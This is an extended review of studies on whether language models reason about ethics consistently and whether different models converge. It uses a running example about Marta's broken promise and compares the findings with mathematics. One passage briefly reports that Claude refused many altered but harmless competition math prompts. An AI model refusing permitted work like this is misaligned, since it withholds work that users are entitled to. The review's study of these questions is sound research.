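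Researchers also test whether irrelevant details change a verdict. In arithmetic, such details are easy to identify, since the colour of the apples doesn't affect how many there are. The colour of the stranger's folder is just as irrelevant to Marta's choice, but people disagree about whether other details matter morally. If the stranger were instead Marta's sister, Ivo would say that the promise still binds her, while many people would say that the relationship matters a great deal.

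Another test is whether a model's choice is consistent with the principle it gives. If a model gives the principle that promises bind whatever the consequences, and then advises Marta to stop, the error resembles one in a proof whose last line doesn't follow. The comparison is loose because a proof includes all its premises and moral advice rarely does, so the advice might depend on an exception the model left out.

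The last measure is the quality of the reasoning steps. Lean can check the steps of a formal proof, but researchers studying moral reasoning have to ask experts what a good answer should contain.

A model can be consistent and still be wrong. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) measures consistency by how often a model's verdict changes when the order of the options is swapped, and separately checks whether the model simply sides with whoever is telling the story.

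### Grading the steps

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests the steps in a model's moral reasoning on 1,000 dilemmas. In 58.6% of them a person wants advice. In the rest an AI system has to decide for itself, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, 23,018 in all. The criteria cover whether a response identifies what matters, reasons clearly, explains how the considerations bear on each other, gives helpful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from −3, for something critically harmful, to 3, for something critically important.

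Criteria for Marta's case might give 3 points for mentioning the promise, 2 for mentioning the stranger's loss, 1 for suggesting that she phone her friend and −2 for advising her to lie about the delay. An answer that mentions the promise and suggests the phone call but ignores the stranger would earn 3 + 1 points, plus 2 for not advising her to lie, for a total of 6 out of 8, or 75%.

For 500 of the dilemmas, a language model graded the reasoning that each tested model wrote before its final answer. Companies usually release only a summary of this reasoning for closed models, so the grader used the summary in those cases.

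The scores correlated only weakly with results on four well-known benchmarks, which cover general knowledge and reasoning, mathematics, coding and user preference. Across 14 models, the correlations lay between −0.245 and 0.216, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. With so few models, a measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the study could have missed a moderate relation.

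The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families that Chiu and colleagues compared. A middle-sized model came first in the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, and the smallest came first in the Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families.

Length may explain much of this. Smaller models tend to write out more of their reasoning, and longer reasoning has more chances to satisfy some criterion. So Chiu and colleagues also report a corrected score, which divides the original by the average length in thousands of characters. If a small model scores 60 with 3,000 characters and a large one scores 50 with 2,000, the corrected scores are 20 and 25, which reverses their order. After this correction, the largest model came first in every family except Gemini 2.5.

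But the corrected score favors short reasoning as crudely as the original favors long reasoning. Two hundred characters of reasoning that scored only 10 points would get a corrected score of 50, higher than both of these models. For closed models, the correction also depends on how long the company's summaries are. So neither score reliably measures the effect of scale.

Models did worst at explaining how competing considerations bear on each other, which the benchmark calls logical process. The paper's text gives an average of 41.5% for this, and MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, repeats the figure. But the rows of the paper's table average 47.9%, and the text's other averages are also lower than the table's. By the table's figures, logical process is only about two points behind helpful guidance, which makes it a much less striking weakness.

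### Listing considerations and using them

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underrates the models because the experts had to list everything a good analysis might mention, while the models had to write an analysis, which sensibly leaves things out. So they had each model write its own list of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done, and used the benchmark's automatic marker to check how much of the experts' content each list covered.

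| Model | Score for the model's own analysis (%) | Experts' content covered by the model's criteria (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |

The three frontier models covered 83.6 to 89.0% of the experts' content, and the four small ones covered 81.2 to 86.2%. On average, the small models were 3 points behind when listing considerations but 15 points behind when writing an analysis.

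The small models that show this gap are also older, and newer small models don't show it. When Zhu and Lazar compared 13 models on all 500 public dilemmas, the average score for a written analysis was 70.9. Gemma 3 4B scored 69.7 and Qwen 3.5 9B scored 72.4, a point higher than Qwen 3.5 397B, a model from the same family that is more than forty times larger. The earlier gap therefore seems more likely to come from differences in post-training than from scale helping models use moral knowledge that even small ones have.

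The listing task may also be too easy to reveal differences. It would be surprising if Mistral 7B v0.1, a model from 2023, understood moral problems nearly as well as GPT-5.4. Perhaps the marker accepted broad criteria, such as whether an answer considers everyone affected, as matches for much more specific ones.

Zhu and Lazar also think that many of the experts' criteria are too narrow. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. When GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the 44% of criteria that seemed to break this rule, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. This is weak evidence that the original criteria were unfair, because more general criteria are easier to satisfy even if the originals were fair, and because AI models rewrote the criteria used to grade AI models.

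The original benchmark contains better evidence for their view. Chiu and colleagues had experts write answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas, and different experts defended each of the two options. The high-quality answers averaged 0.53 for one set of conclusions and 0.55 for the other. So the criteria don't seem to favour either verdict, but even good human answers fall well short of a full score. Zhu and Lazar write that without a human comparison nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is above or below human level. These answers provide a small comparison, which suggests that 60% is respectable.

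The claim that larger models are no better at moral reasoning therefore mostly holds, but for the less discouraging reason that small models already mention most of what the criteria cover. It is still unclear whether larger models weigh those considerations better. A model could mention both the promise and the papers and then recommend something that doesn't follow from what it said about them. Zhu and Lazar accept that lists of criteria can't test for this.

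### Do the reasons match the choices?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six dilemmas, one of them about a broken promise. They classified the models' reasons using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People at stage 1 try to avoid punishment. At stage 4 they appeal to law and social order, at stage 5 to social contracts, and at stage 6 to universal principles. Someone at stage 1 might tell Marta to keep her promise because her friend will be furious otherwise, while someone at stage 6 might give the same advice because everyone ought to be able to rely on promises.

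About 86% of the models' answers fell into the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for human adults, about half of whom reason at stage 4. Scale had a small effect, with differences between small, medium and large models explaining about 5% of the variation. Even Ministral 8B, the smallest model, averaged stage 5.17. Kasat and colleagues attribute these high scores to "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally lies behind such language.

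They also compared the models' reasons with their choices. The two broadly matched in most models, but some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. The gap was largest in middling models, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two large models trained to reason at length. This is some evidence that capable models are more coherent, but two models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of reasoning training.

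Kohlberg's stages are also a poor measure for this purpose, because they classify the reasons people give, and people at any stage can defend either choice. Marta could stop because she is afraid of looking heartless, or because she believes everyone has a duty to help. Stopping itself doesn't seem to be a low-stage or high-stage choice, so it is hard to say when a choice fails to match the reasons given for it.

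Moral philosophers would presumably cluster in the top stages as the models do, so comparing models with ordinary adults doesn't show that the models are only imitating. Post-training rewards talk of rights and dignity, which is typical of those stages, and Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their interpretation circular. Psychologists also dispute the scale itself, and Carol Gilligan objected that it ranks appeals to abstract principle above care for particular people.

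Kasat and colleagues criticize the models for staying at nearly the same stage of moral reasoning in all six dilemmas, which they call rigidity. But a model can give principled reasons every time and still reach different answers, and in a person we would probably call this pattern consistency.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions more directly. They wrote four scenarios and, for each of three moral theories, asked about every scenario in three ways. With help from AI agents, they translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. In one scenario, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child says he is at the grocery store. When the questions about this case appealed to duties, 7 of the 9 pairs of answers conflicted, which is the 78% that the abstract reports as the highest rate.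 Across all scenarios and theories, the paper's tables show 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

Even 18% may be too high. One question about the dying woman suggests that the child is violating a duty by lying, while another, about the opposite act, suggests that telling the truth would put a rigid rule ahead of protecting her. In the paper's worked example, the right choice depends on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. The paper treats this as a conflict, but a sensible person could accept both answers. We also can't learn anything about scale from the study, because it used three small models, the largest with 20 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

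Older research found a different mismatch, between the values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the abstract and their judgments of particular cases. In a 2024 experiment by Nunes and colleagues, reported by MINT Research, those values explained at most 10% of the variation in the models' judgments, compared with 17 to 38% for people. Both models are now long out of date.

Making a model stick to one moral theory isn't an obvious remedy for inconsistency. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that doing so lowered accuracy, measured as agreement with the benchmark's answers, by 7 points. The people who supply such answers seldom reason from a single theory. Scale seems to help with one formal kind of coherence. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest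 models they tested.

### Rewording and leading questions

Counting changed verdicts is cruder than translating answers into logic, but it requires less interpretation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from 2024 and 2025 judged the posts and then edited versions of them.

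Small edits, such as a change in the weather or an added pointless sentence, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, because the models gave a different verdict 4 to 13% of the time when they judged the same text again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3% of the verdicts. Some of those changes may be reasonable, since the way people tell a story can be evidence of how they behaved.

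The way researchers set the task mattered most. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict in one version, moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt in another, and gave no instructions in a third. Only 35.7% of the verdicts were the same in all three. The figure for ordinary posts would probably be higher, because the sample contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including the rare and unstable "no one is at fault". But these changes can't all be defended as sensitivity to the story. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found an even clearer failure: relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers.

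Zhu and Lazar admit that models that write good criteria may still be swayed by irrelevant framing. They cite, among others, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who found that language models amplify human biases in moral decisions. In that study, models preferred doing nothing to acting more strongly than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no", whatever the question. Such a model might say no when asked whether Marta should stop, and no again when asked whether she should walk on.

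Newer models seem more consistent. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of reworded dilemmas. Each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten pairs. Ten pairs can't show much, though, because a model that changed its verdict on one pair in ten would still give matching verdicts on all ten about 35% of the time. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what a model would attend to first and detected no reliable shift in four models. This test is much larger, but it compares overall rates, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

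Madur also compared each model's answers with and without extra reasoning. The extra reasoning changed between 1 and 9% of verdicts and did not make them more consistent when cases were reworded. It did help in some cases where only a person's nationality, age or similar trait varied. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of ten such cases without extra reasoning and in one with it. In all five models, extra reasoning changed the moral theory the model cited more often than it changed the verdict, so the theory may have had little to do with how the model reached its answer. Claude averaged 33 tokens of reasoning and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639, so the comparison barely tested reflection in some models.

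### Irrelevant details and relevant ones

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short emotional passages, such as a description of a foul smell, before moral questions. When the question had an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run accident, unpleasant passages made Llama 3.2 3B almost 30 percentage points less likely to choose the decent option.

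The mood of the passage may explain only part of this. In every model, an unpleasant passage lowered the probability of the decent choice by at most about 9 points compared with a neutral one, so much of the disturbance may come from adding any text at all. Mood had a larger effect on another set of questions, where Gemma 3 4B was 53 points more likely to call everyday behaviour wrong after an unpleasant passage than after a neutral one. Three of the four main models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4.1, so these effects may be much weaker in current frontier models.

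Published dilemmas leave out irrelevant details, which may also make models look better at moral reasoning than they are. MINT Research describes a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which models generally did better than non-expert humans on standard examples. When the researchers wrote new examples that hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

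A consistent reasoner should still respond to details that matter. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed dilemmas in ways many people would consider relevant. They spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the victims family members. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. People in a small survey also shifted, but responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to consequences.

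Sauter and Schirmer found that the number of parameters was among the factors linked to this sensitivity. But greater sensitivity doesn't necessarily make a model more or less consistent. If the stranger's papers became more valuable, Lena should reconsider her verdict, but Ivo should not. We can't tell whether a model was right to change its answer unless we know which principle it was applying.

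### The same pressure in mathematics

Language models used to be fragile at arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that adding one irrelevant clause to grade-school problems cut accuracy by up to 65% (cited in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, 2026). Recent models do much better on easy problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 1,000 grade-school problems with altered details such as names and numbers. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points when it reasoned in ordinary language.

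The strongest models still outperform the rest on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition problems in 13 ways. Frontier models mostly stayed accurate, except Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

Scale helps more clearly in mathematics than in any of the moral studies. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted a mathematical error in the middle of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters lost 35% to 58% of their accuracy, while GPT-5.2 lost 7% and Qwen3 235B lost 3%. These models differ in more than size, but *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found a similar pattern within one old model family, Llama 2, where on harder problems distracting numbers clearly hurt only the smallest model.

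The 1.3-point loss in arithmetic and the 7.5% of changed verdicts in ethics aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that moral reasoning is about six times less stable. The arithmetic figure is a net loss of accuracy, in which new mistakes and new successes partly cancel out, while the ethics figure counts every change, including random ones. The models were also different, and many of the Reddit quarrels were close calls, while every sum had a definite answer. The systems that now prove famous conjectures don't help with the comparison either, because Lean checks that a proof is correct, not that the system would find it again if someone reworded the problem.

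### A test of both subjects

No published study seems to have given the same models the same consistency tests in both ethics and mathematics. The closest is *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025), which divides moral reasoning into two tasks. In the first, a model derives a precept for a particular case from a general value, for example that loyalty requires Marta to be there when the van leaves. In the second, it works out whether an action satisfies the precept, which is close to ordinary deduction.

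When the models wrote their own reasoning, 17 of the 18 did better at applying precepts than at deriving them. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored 80% for deriving precepts and 98% for applying them. Galatolo and colleagues checked the automatic marker against human judgments and found it was right only about 75% of the time, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, we would expect this difference if models, like people, find it easier to say what follows from a principle than to choose one.

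Model size predicted the overall scores well, even after Galatolo and colleagues controlled for differences between model families. This is the best evidence that scale improves moral reasoning, although the second-largest model beat the largest in three of the four families. The researchers did not reword the problems, so the results measure the quality of the reasoning but not its stability.

A better comparison would use several sizes of one model family, with the same training data and post-training, and three sets of problems: math problems, moral dilemmas in which the model has to work out what follows from a stated principle, and moral dilemmas with no stated principle. Researchers would first run every problem many times and keep only those on which a model nearly always gives the same answer, to avoid comparing close calls in ethics with easy math.

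They would then make the same changes to all three sets, such as rewording the problems, adding irrelevant sentences, swapping the options and reversing each question, so that "Should she stop?" becomes "Should she walk on?". They could adapt the rule that *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses for mathematics. For problems that a model always solves in their original form, the paper calls the model's success robust if no type of change lowers its accuracy by more than 10 points, and spurious if at least one lowers it by 25 or more. For dilemmas without an answer key, the researchers could measure how often the model keeps its original verdict instead of how often it is correct.

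The test would also need changes that ought to affect the answer, because otherwise a model that ignored the details of every problem would seem perfectly stable. A model told to apply Ivo's principle should give the same advice however valuable the stranger's papers become, while a model told to apply Lena's should change its advice once they are valuable enough. Suppose large models handled both cases correctly, and as consistently as they do sums, but gave inconsistent answers when they had no principle to apply. They would then be struggling to choose between principles, not to work out what follows from them. If they were also inconsistent when they had a principle, we would have to conclude that their skill at mathematical deduction doesn't fully carry over to moral questions.

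## Do different language models come to agree, and why?

A language model could give the same advice about Marta no matter how the question is worded and still disagree with every other model. Several studies have found that models become more alike as they become more capable. But some of these studies covered topics that have little to do with ethics, and the weaker models may differ partly because they answer almost at random.

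### Choices among 500 outcomes

The best-known evidence comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

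They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. They assumed that this utility varies around an average each time the model answers. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μx and μy, with variances σx² and σy², the model should choose x with probability Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Suppose a model's average utility is 1 for Marta's friend catching the van and 0 for saving the stranger's papers, and both variances are 0.5. The model should then choose the friend with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time.

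If no set of utilities predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are inconsistent. Utilities better predicted the choices of models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and these models also had fewer circular preferences. The rate was under 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random.

Mazeika and colleagues compared different models' preferences, expressed as lists of utilities. The lists were more similar among more capable models, even when different companies had made the models. The researchers also grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and measured how much utilities varied within the group. This variation fell as scores rose, with a correlation of −0.976. However, neighbouring groups share many of the same models, which smooths the trend and inflates the correlation.

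Many of the outcomes do not raise moral questions. Of the 20 examples in the paper's appendix, 12 describe something the model would receive, become or spend time on, such as a horse, a job as a fry cook or three hours of work on an infographic. Two models can agree that $500,000 is better than $10, and that an asteroid strike would be bad, without agreeing on any moral dispute. On a separate list of 150 US policy proposals, which comes closer to ethics, most of the models also clustered together, on the political left.

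Noise in the models' answers could also produce some of the apparent convergence. Suppose the real preferences of two models correlate at 0.8. The reliability of a set of measurements is the share of their variation that reflects real differences. The correlation that researchers observe is the real one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both reliabilities rise from 0.4 to 0.95, the observed correlation rises from 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the models seem to converge although their real preferences are no closer. Small models do answer less consistently, so this probably explains part of the trend.

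### What a forced choice can hide

Mazeika and colleagues also reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment that gave GPT-4o the option of valuing lives from different countries equally, and GPT-4o chose it. When the researchers removed that option, GPT-4o ranked the countries again. When a model can't answer that two lives matter equally, even a slight tendency to pick one answer can look like a moral view.

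A tendency that only broke ties could not explain a ratio of ten to one, because the model would still save ten people rather than one. But the calculation can magnify small differences. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that saving N lives has a utility of a × ln N + b, where a reflects how much the number of lives affects the model's choices and b how much the model favours the country. If two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by 0.46, the exchange rate is e to the power 0.46/a. With a = 1, this is about 1.6 lives for one. With a = 0.2, it is about 10. So a large ratio may arise mainly because the number of people who die has too little effect on the model's choices. That would also be a moral failing, but a different one from valuing some nationalities far above others.

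Researchers have since repeated parts of the study on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and were told that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat work done for one it had ranked low only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Adding a plain instruction to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time. The models' preferences were coherent but apparently didn't motivate them, at least on these tasks, much as Ivo might judge that stopping is wrong and stop anyway.

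Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose tasks and then start work on them. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences. The models also ranked ten types of question similarly, with a typical correlation of 0.79 between two models, and all 20 tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgment. On professional tasks, such as those from law or real estate, the correlations were mostly around 0.5 to 0.6. Strong models tended to resemble other strong models there, and weak models other weak ones. Noise alone would not produce this pattern, since two weak models with noisy rankings should agree least, so some preferences do seem to change with capability.

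But these are preferences about kinds of work, and some models strongly favoured an option because of its position. When Wang and colleagues excluded those models, the link between capability and fewer circular preferences remained fairly strong for questions but was no longer clear for professional tasks. Asking for numbers is also a harder test of consistency than asking for a choice. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), six models estimated amounts such as what a person would pay for a flight, a flat or a hotel room, and no single set of utilities could reproduce the answers.

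### Value profiles and actual verdicts

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave five American and five Chinese models 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each dilemma came with four possible actions, each meant to express a different value, such as benevolence, security or achievement. A model's profile recorded how often it chose each of ten values. The profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher. Among 47 people in the United States, the correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

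The profiles exaggerate how much the models agree, because they record how often a model chose benevolence but not in which dilemmas. Two models could each choose the benevolent action half the time and never do so in the same dilemma. The comparison also exaggerates how much people differ. Each person answered only about 107 questions, while most models answered all 15,000, so chance affected the human profiles far more. When Huang and colleagues repeated a question, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time. Averaging across people removes much of this noise, and the average human profile matched the models' at 0.99, about as closely as the models' profiles matched each other.

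A larger study, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reached a different conclusion about how close models are to people. It compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and reports that advanced models form a tight cluster at or beyond the edge of the human range. But the cluster seems fairly loose by the paper's own figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro lies 1.505 from the human average and Doubao 1.5 lies 0.536 from it, so the two must be at least 0.969 apart, nearly twice the average distance between people (0.527). Part of the reported tightness is the small spread of each model's own answers, which is evidence that each model is consistent, not that the models agree with each other.

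The wording of a question can also hide disagreement between models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports tests of four OpenAI models on the footbridge case. On wordings that described the case, the models that reason before answering favoured pushing the man 43 to 71% of the time, while the others never did. With an earlier study's wording, the measured difference was about a tenth as large, perhaps because that wording triggered refusals. Most philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey would not push the man, so the extra reasoning may have moved these models away from expert opinion as well as from other models.

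### Closer to people on one test and further away on another

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) put thousands of similar dilemmas to 75 model configurations, some of which were the same model with and without extended reasoning. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the victims' ages, their number and whether they were crossing legally. For each model, Takemoto calculated how much each factor changed the model's choices and measured how far these nine numbers were from the human averages.

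Larger models were closer to people. The distance was roughly proportional to S to the power −0.10, where S is the number of parameters. At that rate, making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving the distance requires a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for only about half of the variation, and the sizes of closed models are estimates. Extended reasoning also brought models closer to people, especially small models.

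The distances also varied less among larger models. Takemoto leaves open whether the models are converging on one moral outlook or only becoming more consistent. Consistency probably explains some of the trend, because a model that answered at random would show no effect of any factor and so would be far from people. But if models keep getting closer to the same human average, they must eventually get closer to each other, since two models within distance d of the same point cannot be more than 2d apart.

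Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, seems to have found the opposite. He asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4, such as a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, most models judged cruelty, unfairness and attacks on liberty more harshly, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity more leniently. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average.

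Both findings can be true, because the studies covered different things. The Moral Machine is mainly about whose lives to save, and people in the original experiment strongly favoured saving more lives and saving humans rather than pets. It has no questions about betraying an employer or ignoring a father's orders, the kinds of case where Kirgis found models more lenient than Americans. A model that gave increasing weight to harm and less to loyalty could move closer to people's answers on the first test and further from them on the second. The human samples also differed, with volunteers from around the world in one and Americans in the other. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same models both sets of questions and comparing their answers with those of the same people.

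Kirgis writes in his abstract that models differ from one another and from people, and that these differences grow with capability. His results show growth only in the distance from people, which he reads from a chart that reduces the ratings to two dimensions. The same chart shows models clustering by company, so companies produce different moral outlooks, but he doesn't measure whether the gaps between companies grow. The more capable models tend to move in the same direction, so they can end up further from people but closer to each other. For example, Americans might rate an act of disloyalty 2.5 on average, two older models 2.3 and 1.9, and their successors 1.5 and 1.4.

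### The same verdict for different reasons

Ivo and Lena both thought that Marta should keep her promise, but for different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues looked for the same pattern in people and models in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026). They chose 500 short cases from an existing benchmark, and three people from a pool of five judged each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and four smaller open models judged the same cases. For many cases, they also had to choose the principles behind their verdict from a list that included harm, justice, respect and promise-keeping.

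The three frontier models agreed with each other on 91.2% of verdicts, slightly more than the people, who agreed on 88.1%. Each frontier model matched the human majority on 88 to 89% of cases. Agreement about principles was much lower. The study measures it as the number of principles both judges chose, divided by the number at least one chose. If Ivo cites promise-keeping and respect, and Lena cites promise-keeping and harm, they share one principle out of three, for a score of 0.33.

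| Who is compared | Overlap in principles on commonsense cases |
|---|---|
| People with models | 0.350 |
| People with each other | 0.420 |
| Open models with each other | 0.566 |
| Frontier models with each other | 0.687 |

People scored only 0.420 with each other, so their score of 0.350 with models is not as low as it sounds. Much of the mismatch therefore arises because a wrong act usually breaks several principles, and judges mention different ones. It is more striking that the frontier models overlapped with each other far more than people did in the principles they chose.

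The models also differed systematically from people. In one case, someone who is supposed to pay a toll says, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. In cases like this about duties and excuses, people chose promise-keeping more often than any other principle (26.9% of their choices). Models chose it much less often and relied more on harm, respect and justice. This fits the leniency about disloyalty that Kirgis found.

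The difference could matter for Marta. If a neighbour came to help with the sofa, breaking the promise would do little harm. A model that had based its advice mainly on harm should then change that advice, but Ivo should not change his. *MoReBench* rewards a model for mentioning the right considerations, so it would not reveal this difference unless researchers also changed the case.

Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that their five judges came from similar Central European backgrounds. They also treat the principles as a model's stated reasons, which may not be what produced its verdict. If the stated principles have little effect on verdicts, the frontier models may be more alike in how they talk about ethics than in how they decide ethical questions.

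### How much is the agreement worth?

Two judges who work independently and are usually right will usually agree. If each is right 95.4% of the time on yes-or-no questions, they will agree on 0.954² + 0.046², or about 91.2%, of cases. The frontier models agreed at this rate. But two judges with the same mistaken principle could agree just as often. The rate of agreement doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so we need to know whether models tend to make the same mistakes.

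Different language models do come to agree on questions with an answer key, and they often agree even when they are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random guesses among them would have matched a third of the time. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

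Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This may be partly because accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, which often have one especially tempting wrong answer. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. Under either explanation, the models still aren't independent, and in ethics we have no answer key for checking which of their shared answers are wrong.

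Consulting more judges helps much less when their errors are correlated. Suppose ten judges rate how wrong it would be for Marta to stop, from 0 to 100, and assume for the sake of the example that there is a correct rating. Each judge's errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten ratings has a standard deviation of 10/√10, or about 3.2.

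Now suppose that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of n ratings is then the variance of one rating multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The group is therefore worth as much as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.8, ten judges are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10/8.2, or about 1.2 independent judges. The standard deviation of their average is about 9.1, only slightly lower than a single judge's. Even a million judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.8 = 1.25 independent ones. With r = 0.2, ten judges would be equivalent to about 3.6.

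In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured a correlation close to 0.8, though in forecasting rather than ethics. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. The contrast may be exaggerated, because the human figures come from another study and because some events surprise everyone, which makes errors correlate even without a shared bias. For example, two people who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors.

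Nobody can calculate r for moral verdicts without knowing which verdicts are errors. But models learn from much of the same text and go through similar post-training, so we have no good reason to assume their moral errors are independent. Ten models that tell Marta to keep her promise may provide little more evidence than one.

### A debunking argument about training

Even a single model's ethical judgment would be good evidence if training had made the model a reliable judge. Street's dilemma raises doubt about whether natural selection made humans reliable judges, and a similar argument applies to the way developers train models.

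1. Developers train models towards moral answers that people write, approve of or state as principles.
2. This training would have favoured the same answers even if they were false.
3. So we can explain why models agree about ethics without assuming that their answers are true.
4. We have no independent way to check those answers.
5. So the models' agreement gives us no reason to trust their answers beyond the reasons we already had to trust the people behind the training.

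The second step is different in mathematics. If a model in training submits a proof with an error, Lean rejects it, even if everyone at the company likes the proof. A model that earns rewards this way has to get better at deriving results correctly. It may still start from bad axioms, but its rewards don't depend on anyone's opinion. When people compare two answers about Marta, the one they prefer earns the reward whether or not it is right. Replacing these people with written principles makes the standard more explicit, but someone at the company still has to choose the principles.

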